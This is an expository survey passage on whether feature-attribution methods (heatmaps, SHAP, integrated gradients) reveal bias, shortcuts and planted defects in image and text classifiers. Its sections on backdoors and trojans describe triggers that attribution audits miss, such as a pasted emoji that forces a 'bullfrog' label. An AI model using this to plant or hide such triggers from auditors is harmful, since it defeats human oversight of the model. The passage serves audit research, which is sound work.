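Images have no named columns to compare, so auditors compare heatmaps. In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) trained five models to distinguish doctors from nurses, varying the share of men among the doctors and of women among the nurses. For each model, they examined 200 heatmaps and counted those that highlighted the face, hair or another gendered feature. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between people who fit the stereotype (male doctors and female nurses) and those who don't. The last column gives the difference in error rates between these two groups, counting only the images with gendered heatmaps.

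| Men among training doctors | Accuracy gap (points) | Gendered heatmaps | Error gap among those (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 | 19% | 59.6 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 20% | 15.7 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 16% | 10.8 |
| 25% | 9.2 | 18% | 17.6 |
| 0% | 25.9 | 19% | 39.3 |

(The accuracies that Tong and Kagal list for the balanced model imply a gap of 4.0, not 2.0.) The share of gendered heatmaps barely changes between the fairest model and the most biased one. The last column follows the accuracy gap much better, but computing it requires the true occupation and gender of the person in each image, which are enough to measure the accuracy gap directly.

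A 2026 study of eye disease found an even weaker link. Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, on a dataset of 90,595 images. It caught 77% of cases among patients of Indian origin but only 54% among Caucasian patients. To compare the heatmaps, they scaled each one to sum to 1, averaged them within each ethnic group, and computed

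$$\text{ECS}(g_1, g_2) = 1 - \text{JS}(\mu_{g_1} \,\|\, \mu_{g_2})$$

where $\mu_g$ is a group's average heatmap and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Each group's average similarity to the other four was between 0.89 and 0.92 with one heatmap method and between 0.85 and 0.88 with another. Similarity had no significant correlation with performance, although five groups are far too few to settle that.

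An auditor who saw only these heatmaps would have had no reason to suspect a gap of 23 points. But the design made the gap hard to see, because Djoumessi and Berens included only correctly classified images, which left out the missed cases that make up the gap. Averaging also blurs lesions that appear in different places. And a score of 0.88 means less similarity than it sounds. The formula would also give 0.88 if one group's average heatmap put 70% of its weight on the left half of the image and another's put 70% on the right, with the same pattern within each half.

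The labels offer a better clue. The mildest grade of the disease, presumably the hardest to detect, makes up 46% of cases among Caucasian patients but 31% among patients of Indian origin. This can't be the whole explanation, because the share is 49% among Asian patients, yet the network caught 68% of their cases.

### Checking whether a proxy is gone

Heatmaps may be more useful when the auditor already suspects a particular region. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues, in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, studied smile detectors trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Neckties correlate strongly with being male, so a model can use them as a proxy for gender. In this 2025 study, the team strengthened the correlation between neckties and smiling in the training data, applied several methods for reducing bias, and measured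 the saliency in a rectangle around the necktie area in four ways:

- the share of the image's total saliency that falls in the rectangle
- the average drop in saliency per pixel after the repair
- the fraction of pixels in the rectangle whose saliency fell
- whether the average drop across images is statistically significant ($p < 0.01$)

If the rectangle holds 20 of 100 units of saliency before the repair and 5 of 100 after it, the first measure falls from 20% to 5%. The other measures can improve even if saliency shrinks everywhere and the model still relies on the tie as much as on anything else. The significance test doesn't measure the size of the drop, so a tiny drop can pass if there are enough images.

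Removing the model's internal representation of the necktie moved saliency out of the rectangle and narrowed the gap in error rates, but it also reduced accuracy. Retraining the model with a fairness objective also shifted saliency. Adjusting the decision threshold left the heatmaps unchanged because it changes only the cutoff applied to the model's output. A heatmap can therefore help show whether a repair changed the model's use of a region, but not whether the final decisions became fairer.

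This experiment compares the error rates of people with and without neckties, not men's and women's. A detector that stops using the tie could switch to hair or jawline, as the census model switched to marital status when its developers suppressed sex. To rule that out, Sztukiewicz and colleagues would have had to compare men's and women's error rates before and after the repair.

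## The case against: defects nobody has named in advance

The researchers who measured saliency around neckties knew where to look before they computed a heatmap. Sceptics say that most of the famous successes depended on similar prior knowledge, because anyone can tell that a copyright tag or a patch of snow is an improper cue. But an auditor usually receives a model without a list of its defects, and some of them may be invisible to people or look like proper evidence. On this view, the case studies show only that attribution can confirm what an auditor already suspects.

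Case studies are also a biased sample, because few people publish an audit in which the heatmaps looked fine and the model failed anyway. The sceptics therefore plant defects in models and count how often attribution reveals them.

### Four kinds of bug

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues sorted bugs by whether they enter through the training data, the model's weights or the inputs the model receives in use. They planted four bugs in image classifiers and tested about 15 attribution methods on them.

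| Bug | How the team planted it | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | put every bird against sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | high scores on the background |
| Wrong labels | flipped 10% of the training labels | almost no change |
| Damaged weights | replaced trained weights with random ones, from the top layer down | almost no change for some methods |
| Unfamiliar inputs | gave pictures of clothing to models trained on other things | often no visible difference |

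The model relied heavily on the shortcut, classifying 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal that went with them. The team used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare each method's heatmaps with an ideal heatmap that had all its weight on the background. SSIM is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. So most methods caught this bug, though the background was large and easy to see.

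To test for wrong labels, the team compared heatmaps of the same image from two models, one trained with the image's correct label and one with a wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This isn't very surprising, because a heatmap shows where the evidence is, and a dog's outline can get high scores whether the model classifies it as a dog or a bird. In a small trial, a method that ranks training images by their influence on the model did better, narrowing the search to an average of 11% of the training set.

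A more basic fault is that some heatmaps hardly depend on the network's upper layers, so they can't show what the model learned there. Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, produced nearly the same heatmap after damage to the weights had made the upper layers random. So did several related methods, including one variant of LRP. LRP is also the method that found the copyright tag, though possibly in a different variant.

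### Fifty-four people testing dog classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and heatmaps from one of three methods. They said whether they would recommend the model for sale, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and why.

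They firmly rejected a model with a random top layer, a model trained on random labels, and a sound model applied to breeds it had never seen. Their main reason was that the predictions were wrong. We learn little about heatmaps from this, because nobody needs a heatmap to reject a model that gets the breed wrong most of the time.

The fourth defective model had learned to recognise each dog breed by the background of the image. The testers saw its predictions for dogs with the same backgrounds as in training, so most of those predictions were presumably right. The table shows the mean ratings.

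| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Adebayo and colleagues stress that the testers did not reject this model as clearly as the others, and that some would still have sold it. But with two of the three methods, testers rated it at least 1.5 points below the sound model, and most said that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the image. Those results are better for attribution than the study's own summary suggests. With the third method, integrated gradients, testers slightly preferred the defective model. The study also had no group that worked without heatmaps, and testers may have suspected a problem from the pictures alone, since every beagle stood in a canyon and every chihuahua against a blue sky.

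The team also points out that most people know what dogs look like. Testers might rely more on the heatmaps when they can't judge the predictions themselves, as with most X-rays.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

The researchers in that study knew about the shortcut and measured it directly. A follow-up, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), examines what happens when the auditor doesn't know about the shortcut. Its example is an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray.

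They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset they added one of three signals to a single class: a text tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background. They then checked that the model relied on the signal $c$ by adding it to images that the model had not assigned to the affected class $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x + c) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big)$$

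If adding a tag to 100 X-rays of adult hands makes the model classify 90 of them as children's hands, the score is 0.90. A model counted as defective if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals.

The team compared heatmaps by SSIM in four ways:

- **Known signal:** the defective model's heatmap for an image with the signal, against an ideal heatmap that covers only the signal. High is good.
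- **Cause for concern:** the defective model's heatmap against the sound model's, for images without the signal. Low is good, because an auditor who has never seen the signal might then notice something odd.
- **False alarm:** the defective model's heatmap against the sound model's, for images with the signal. Low is good.
- **False alarm against the ideal:** the sound model's heatmap for an image with the signal, against the ideal heatmap for the defective model. Low is good.

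The table shows the results for hand X-rays. The team treats similarity scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Signal and method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm against the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Tag, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Tag, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
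| Blur, gradient | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 | – |
| Blur, integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 | – |
| Blur, guided backpropagation | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | – |

The heatmaps mostly showed the tag when the image contained it, but they did not show the blur even when it was there. No method scored above 0.35 for the blur on any of the three datasets. A blur has no outline and covers the whole background, so an auditor has no distinct region to point to.

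The results for images without the signal are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods failed to reveal the unknown tag. But a cause-for-concern value of 0.37 is weak similarity on their own scale, so the two models' heatmaps looked quite different. A comparison between two sound models is missing. If their heatmaps also have a similarity of 0.37, the difference doesn't indicate a defect. The engineer in the example has only one model and so can't make either comparison.

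"Unknown" here also means, strictly, that the auditor never looks at an image containing the signal. An auditor with access to the training data would come across the tag, as people did with the horse photographs, but an outside auditor using her own images might not.

In a second experiment, 200 people rated dog classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a model before. The team warned a random group about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. These are the median ratings of the defective model:

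| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how sensitive a model is to a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images, so someone has to think of the concept first. Only the people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the defective model. Heatmaps lowered the median rating by a point, which may be enough to make someone recheck the model but not to stop a hospital from using it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods can confirm that a model relies on a visible signal if the practitioner already knows what the signal is.

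### False alarms

The heatmaps also highlighted signals that the model didn't use. On tagged dog photographs, gradient heatmaps from the model without the defect had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal heatmap for a model that relies on the tag, while the defective model's heatmaps scored 0.71. An auditor who compared the two models by this measure would have concluded that the wrong one relied on the tag.

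Some of this may be a weak but real signal, because a "sound" model could still change its answer on up to 10% of images when the team added the tag. But the defective models changed theirs on at least 85%, and the heatmaps hardly reflected that difference. Sharp, high-contrast objects probably get high scores in many models, whether or not the model relies on them.

False alarms matter as much to an auditor as misses because most of the cues that a model could improperly use play no part in its predictions. Suppose a set of X-rays contains 40 such cues, and the model uses two of them. A method that highlights both, along with half of the other 38, gives the auditor 21 leads, of which 19 are false. If each takes half a day to test, she spends about two weeks on cues that the model doesn't use. If she doesn't test them, she may reject a good model or make its developers remove legitimate evidence.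 She may also stop trusting the method after a dozen false leads.

The successful audits mostly avoided this problem by changing the cue and measuring the effect. Their reports usually omit how many other highlighted cues turned out to be harmless, so readers can't calculate a false-alarm rate from them.

### Twenty-four abnormal models against twelve normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, supply the comparison between sound models that was missing. They trained 12 normal networks on ImageNet (a benchmark with 1,000 classes of photographs), identical except for the random seed, and collected 24 abnormal ones. For each image, they measured how far the suspect model's heatmap $z$ lay from the normal models' heatmaps $z_1, \dots, z_n$, relative to how far those lay from each other:

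$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

If two normal models' heatmaps are 0.20 apart on average and the suspect's is 0.30 from them, $A$ is 1.5. A method detects an abnormal model if the model's average $A$ over 50 ordinary test images is higher than every normal model's. The table gives the number of models detected. Grad-CAM highlights broad regions using the network's last convolutional layer. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misclassify any image containing a certain trigger.

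| Abnormality | Models | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy, stylised or adversarial images | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Class number printed on some or all training images | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| One class missing from the training data | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in the training data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods did well on the models in the first row, but most of these had visibly lower accuracy, so an ordinary test would have caught them. No attribution method detected more than six of the other 14 models.

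Integrated gradients detected all four models that had learned to read the printed class number, although none of the 50 test images had a number on it. This counts against the sceptics, because it shows that a heatmap can show signs of a shortcut even when the image doesn't contain the feature the model learned to use. But the same method missed five of the six backdoors, and an auditor who doesn't know what the defect is can't know which method to trust.

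Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the score $A$ was highest on the images where the model misbehaved. They report that 54% of their results were no better than chance. Most of these results come from a different technique, which synthesises pictures of what a layer responds to. For the four attribution methods alone, 36 of 56 results had an AUC above 0.7, their threshold for acceptable performance. Twenty-four of the 36 were for backdoors, where the methods were nearly perfect. The remaining results were mixed, and for the printed number the AUC ranged from 0.42 to 0.85.

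Denain and Steinhardt designed these tests to be easy, so they give more weight to the failures than to the passes. Real models differ in much more than their random seed, which would make an abnormal heatmap harder to pick out.

### Triggers that aren't in the data

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 backdoors, which they call trojans, in an ImageNet network. Four were triggered by patches pasted into the image, four by textures that changed the style of the whole image, and four by everyday objects already in the photograph. With a smiley emoji pasted in, the network classified images as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. It classified photographs containing a fork as "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

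Researchers tested 16 attribution methods on 100 images that already contained a trigger patch, an advantage no auditor would have. They measured the correlation between each heatmap and the patch's true location in two networks. The baseline was an edge detector, which marks outlines in the image without using the network.

Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME and a sampling version of Shapley values, did somewhat better than the detector on average, and the remaining ten did not. This is a poor result, but the test is strict. The patch covered about 8% of the image, and a heatmap that highlighted only the emoji's eyes would get a low correlation, though it might well be enough for a person to recognize the patch. Casper and colleagues also warn that occlusion works poorly on very small or very large features and on sets of features that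 act together.

Their wider argument doesn't depend on these numbers. An attribution method explains the model's output on an input that somebody already has. If no available input contains the trigger, no heatmap can highlight it, however faithful the method is. Suppose the toy toxicity model had another rule that added 5 to the log-odds whenever a text contained the word "lighthouse". The model would then give a harmless text about a lighthouse a 95% probability of being toxic. But occlusion, LIME and Shapley values run the model only on the given text and versions of it with words removed, so their scores for any text without that word would be the same as before.

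This seriously limits an auditor, because many important failures happen on inputs nobody thought to collect. Casper and colleagues add that, for inputs the auditor does have, looking directly at how the model handles them may work just as well.

The team prefers feature synthesis, which constructs an input from scratch to produce a chosen output and doesn't need an example of the trigger. They tested nine such tools with 1,000 people, who saw the synthesised images and had to pick the true trigger from eight options. The best tools did much better than the 12.5% expected from guessing, but none reached 50% on average, and none worked for the textures. The team writes that synthesis tools "do more with less" than attribution. The comparison is loose, because synthesis was scored by people's answers and the attribution heatmaps by a correlation. A planted trojan is also usually a very strong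 association, so real defects may be harder to find with either approach.

The argument is strongest for triggers that are far from anything in the data. Attribution can sometimes help an auditor find problem inputs slightly beyond the data. Mudrakarta and colleagues used attribution scores on ordinary questions to build new prefixes that made the model fail. Casper and colleagues acknowledge similar work on text, in which attribution guided a search for adversarial inputs close to existing ones. Such a search probably wouldn't find the trigger "lighthouse".

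### Differences that people can't see

The most direct reply to the 2022 study came later that year, when Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the study's metrics are hard to interpret. In their test with artificial heatmaps, pure noise got a known-signal score of 0.965 and perfect heatmaps got 1.000, so the metric barely separated a useless method from an ideal one.

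They propose training a classifier to do the auditor's job:

1. Train 100 models that rely on a planted signal and 100 that don't.
2. Compute heatmaps from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell which kind a heatmap came from.
3. Test the classifier on heatmaps from the other 30 of each kind.

The table gives results for integrated gradients on two datasets of simple shapes. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing would give 0.5. "Unaffected images" don't contain the signal and show shapes other than the one linked to it.

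| Planted signal | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, unaffected images | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, unaffected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The heatmaps contained a lot of information about the defect, even for images unrelated to it and for signals with no location. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see nothing obviously wrong in them. The sceptics' user studies may therefore have measured what people can notice in a heatmap as much as what attribution can reveal.

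The near-perfect results warrant some caution because the two sets of models learned from different training data. The classifier may have detected some other trace of that difference rather than the reliance itself. The shapes are also far simpler than X-rays.

An auditor could hardly use this method as it stands. The classifier learned from 70 models with a particular defect and 70 without it, so somebody had to know the defect to build them. An auditor would need the classifier to recognise defects it wasn't trained on, but Cardozo and colleagues don't report whether one trained on squares would recognise a model that relies on stripes. Denain and Steinhardt's approach doesn't need examples of the defect, but it needs a set of normal models, and they admit that nobody has such a set for a large new model. An auditor who had a sound model for the same task could also recommend using that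 model instead.

A more practical option is to build the comparison from the training data. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, train two extra models, one for the same task on data balanced by an attribute such as sex, and one that predicts sex from the image. They divide the images into regions, rank the regions by attribution score for each model, and take each region's median rank over the test set. If the audited model's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the balanced model's, the audited model is probably using sex as a shortcut. This can work for brain scans, where networks can identify a patient's sex but doctors generally can't see how. The auditor has to name the attribute but not the visible cue, which is an advance on looking at heatmaps one by one. The auditor also needs the training data, which outsiders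 often don't get.

Other recent work also relies on knowing what to look for. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) scores a method by how many of its top pixels fall inside a patch the researchers planted. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) maps shortcuts linked to known sensitive attributes, and leaves unknown ones to slice discovery, which searches the data for subsets where the model does badly. The clearest exception is still the aeroplane padding, which nobody had suspected before spectral relevance analysis found it.

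For text, an auditor may not need a second model. *UNMASK* (2026) takes a candidate cue and looks for training texts that contain it but have a label that contradicts it. Suppose "Spielberg" goes with positive reviews, and the model calls 30% of the negative reviews that mention him positive, but only 10% of the other negative reviews. A significance test on the two rates then shows whether the cue deserves a closer look. This works only if the data contain such counterexamples. If a tag appears only on horse pictures, somebody has to create the counterexample, for instance by pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car.

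## Whether a high score means the model relies on the feature

Suppose a classifier for hotel reviews outputs 1 if a text contains "never" or "not", and 0 otherwise. A guest writes that she will never return and would not recommend the place. Removing either word leaves the other, so the output stays at 1 and occlusion gives both words a score of 0. Shapley values average over the orders in which words can be added. Whichever of the two is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5.

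Both calculations are correct, but an auditor who read only the occlusion scores would conclude that the model relies on neither word, even though only those two words affect its output.

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) generalizes this example to any two inputs that play the same role when only one is needed. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) explains the disagreement: removal measures whether a word is necessary in the full text, while Shapley values divide the whole change from the baseline among the words. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) discusses another kind of explanation, a set of features just large enough to determine the prediction. In this example, "never" and "not" are each such a set on their own. "The model relies on this word" can therefore mean several things, and an auditor has to choose one meaning before checking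 whether a score is right.

Shapley values aren't always the safer choice. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes-or-no features, here called A and B:

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the first row, A is 1, so the output is 1 whatever B is. Yet SHAP gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.25. SHAP handles a missing feature by averaging the output over that feature's possible values, so it starts from the mean of all four outputs, 0.75. Adding A first raises this to 1, a gain of 0.25. Adding B first raises it to 1.25, and adding A then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. A's score is the average of its gain and loss, which is 0. Occlusion gets this case right, because switching B to 0 changes nothing, while switching A to 0 changes the output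 to 1.5.

Létoffé and colleagues call this a flaw in SHAP and propose corrected scores based on which features guarantee the prediction. A more charitable reading is that B matters to the model on other inputs, which SHAP averages over. Either way, an auditor who took a score of 0 to mean "not used" would be wrong about the only feature that matters for this input.

Overlapping features in real data cause similar trouble. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) reports that when exact copies of features were added to a malware dataset, the original features lost 40% to 50% of their attribution to the copies, although the predictions stayed the same. In theory, each of $m$ interchangeable features gets $1/m$ of the attribution. If a lender's data has five equivalent columns for where people live, each column gets a fifth, and perhaps none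 reaches the top of the list. An auditor should add up the scores of related columns before ranking them. The order within such a group means little. In a simulation in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), two correlated features had equal effects, and their SHAP ranking flipped about half the time.

### Tests on models with known answers

Researchers have also tested attribution methods on models whose workings they control. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that, at a minimum, a heatmap that shows what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In one test they randomised the network's weights from the top layer down, as the 2020 study of planted bugs later did, and in another they trained networks on shuffled labels.

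Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomized, as they should. Those from guided backpropagation hardly changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector. Integrated gradients and input times gradient were harder to judge. Their signed scores stopped correlating with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible. Both methods multiply gradients by the pixel values (or their distance from the baseline), so the heatmap shows the outline of the image whatever the weights are. A person judging by eye could easily have accepted a heatmap from a network with randomized weights.

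These checks are less decisive than they first seemed, because a method can fail on one task and pass on another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes networks trained on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the check. A pass shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights in some way.

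Bastings and colleagues set a harder test for text by planting shortcuts. They invented new tokens, inserted them into real texts, and let the tokens determine the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** one token determines the label.
- **Token in context:** a token determines the label only if a second token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** the order of two tokens determines the label.

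The resulting models were at least 99.7% accurate on texts where only the shortcut predicted the label, while models that had never seen the shortcut were 50% accurate. The planted tokens therefore had to be the most important ones. The table shows the share of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut in short film-review sentences. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text word by word.

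| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
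| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The L2 gradient was nearly perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it typically found only one token of a pair. Input times gradient always found single-token shortcuts on the LSTM, but an auditor who then used it on BERT would have missed them in 71% of the texts. Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Another study from around the same time found planted single-token shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to its use of the mean. In longer comments from the toxicity dataset, the two tokens of a pair usually ranked first and second when BERT's gradients were scored with the L2 norm, but with the mean an auditor would have had to read about 70 tokens down the list to find both.

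These figures come from one training run per model. Real shortcuts rarely predict the label perfectly, and weaker cues are probably harder to find.

Planting a cue doesn't establish what a model uses if the model can classify accurately without that cue. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* to the 2020 test with birds against sky and dogs in bamboo, which treated a heatmap as correct only if it fell on the background. They trained a model on that dataset and found that it was accurate with either the background or the animal alone. As in the "never or not" problem, either cue was enough, so a heatmap on the dog wasn't necessarily wrong.

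Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning labels at random and then altering only the images with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark. The original picture no longer predicts the label, so an accurate network must be using the alteration. They trained 100 networks on bird photographs with five kinds of alteration, and 70% of the networks passed 95% accuracy. SHAP did best on these, with 69% of its attribution inside the altered region. But that region covered 40% of the image on average, so attribution scattered at random would have scored 40%.

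The methods often found a watermark's presence more easily than its absence. A network can classify an image as negative because it has no watermark, which leaves nothing obvious to highlight in a heatmap. An auditor who studies only the rejected loan applications or the healthy X-rays could therefore miss a cue.

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The model was over 97% accurate, which it could achieve only by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and got 8.6% of the attention.

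Deletion tests for faithfulness can miss words that matter, just as occlusion can. In the hotel review, a method that ranks "never" first gets a comprehensiveness of 0 when the tester removes only that word, even though it is one of only two that matter. This may partly explain why faithfulness scores didn't predict which methods find social bias.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit than failures on particular models, which might only mean that the methods need better settings. In this example, two loan models use only income, and an applicant earns $40,000. The table gives the probability of approval.

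| Income | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $30,000 | 0.475 | 0.70 |
| $40,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| $50,000 | 0.725 | 0.50 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values each give income a score of 0.50 in both models when the baseline income is zero, because completeness requires the score to equal 0.60 − 0.10. The score therefore doesn't show that earning more would help the applicant under the first model but hurt her under the second.

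The theorem extends this to models with many features. It applies to every method that is complete and also linear, which means that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The baseline includes some values outside the range that the auditor is asking about. A single training example out there is enough.
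2. The possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Then for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. An auditor who relies on the score alone, whatever rule she uses to read it, can't guarantee better results than guessing:

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

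Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting its absence. Both are taken here as the worst case across all the models the auditor can't rule out. If her rule guarantees 90% sensitivity, its guaranteed specificity is at most 10%, which she could match by flagging 90% of features at random.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, since a worst case may not be typical. In a family of simple polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of the score disagreed with the actual direction of the effect at least a quarter of the time. They then trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets and tested how well the scores predicted whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output would respond strongly when the feature changed by up to 10% of its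 range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

The image test was more demanding than most audits, because it treated each pixel as a separate feature. An auditor looking for a hospital tag is interested in a whole region, where hundreds of weak pixel scores may add up to a useful signal.

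The theorem covers two questions that auditors often ask: whether changing a feature would help or hurt a particular person, and whether the output is sensitive to a suspected cue. It holds even for very small changes, although the plain gradient, which isn't complete, is reliable there. It does not cover linear models, for which all the usual methods give the right answer, or questions that completeness answers directly, such as what the feature gaps between two groups add up to. It also doesn't cover occlusion or LIME, though they can fail in other ways. Scores may still help auditors decide what to test, since a hint can be useful without a guarantee.

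Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a similar result by asking how much an explanation narrows down the model's predictions on other inputs. SHAP scores can't rule out any pattern of predictions on a sample of other inputs if the decision tree could be of any depth, but they can rule some out if the tree is known to be shallow. Gradients likewise become informative if the auditor knows the function is smooth enough. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more doesn't solve the problem. Günther and colleagues consider this a serious problem in legal and safety-critical settings but a smaller one for debugging, where a developer can check each lead.

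### Errors that come from the method

Some high scores result from biases in the attribution method. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) gave BERT and the newer ModernBERT unsolvable tasks. In one, each text was a random string of 20 full stops and commas with a random label. No position or symbol carried any information, so over 1,000 test texts the top-scoring token should have fallen in each position about equally often.

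Plain gradients strongly favoured the first position on ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues measured the distance from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1, and plain gradients on this task scored 0.53 on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT. Integrated gradients, without multiplying by the input, scored only 0.11 and 0.16 but showed some preference for full stops over commas. Across the three artificial tasks, ModernBERT tended to have less position bias than BERT but more bias towards particular symbols.

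Part of this preference may come from the models, since even a network trained on random labels may really respond more to the first token. But the methods disagreed about the same networks, so at least some of the preference came from the methods. The usual deletion tests did not reveal this, because their values were near zero for every method. The preferences were smaller on a task that the models could solve, detecting statements about causes. BERT's scores were still slightly higher for the last of three sentences, even though every sentence appeared equally often in each position.

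A second source of error affects methods that mask parts of the input. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but changes its prediction to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, even though the tumour is still visible. LIME and SHAP run the model on many partly masked images, so their scores mix the effect of losing information with the model's reaction to black squares.

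To measure this missingness bias, they compare how often the model predicts each class $c$ on clean inputs ($p_c$) and on randomly masked ones ($q_c$):

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a model predicts "tumour" for 50% of clean scans but 20% of masked ones, the bias is 0.19. If masking doesn't change these percentages, the bias is 0.

Their correction, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its raw outputs $z$ to $Wz + b$. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the adjusted prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the unmasked one, with a separate adjustment for each amount of masking. On chest X-rays, the bias fell from 0.170 to 0.009, compared with 0.027 after retraining the whole model on masked images. With MCal, LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans also scored better on sufficiency, the test that keeps only the top features.

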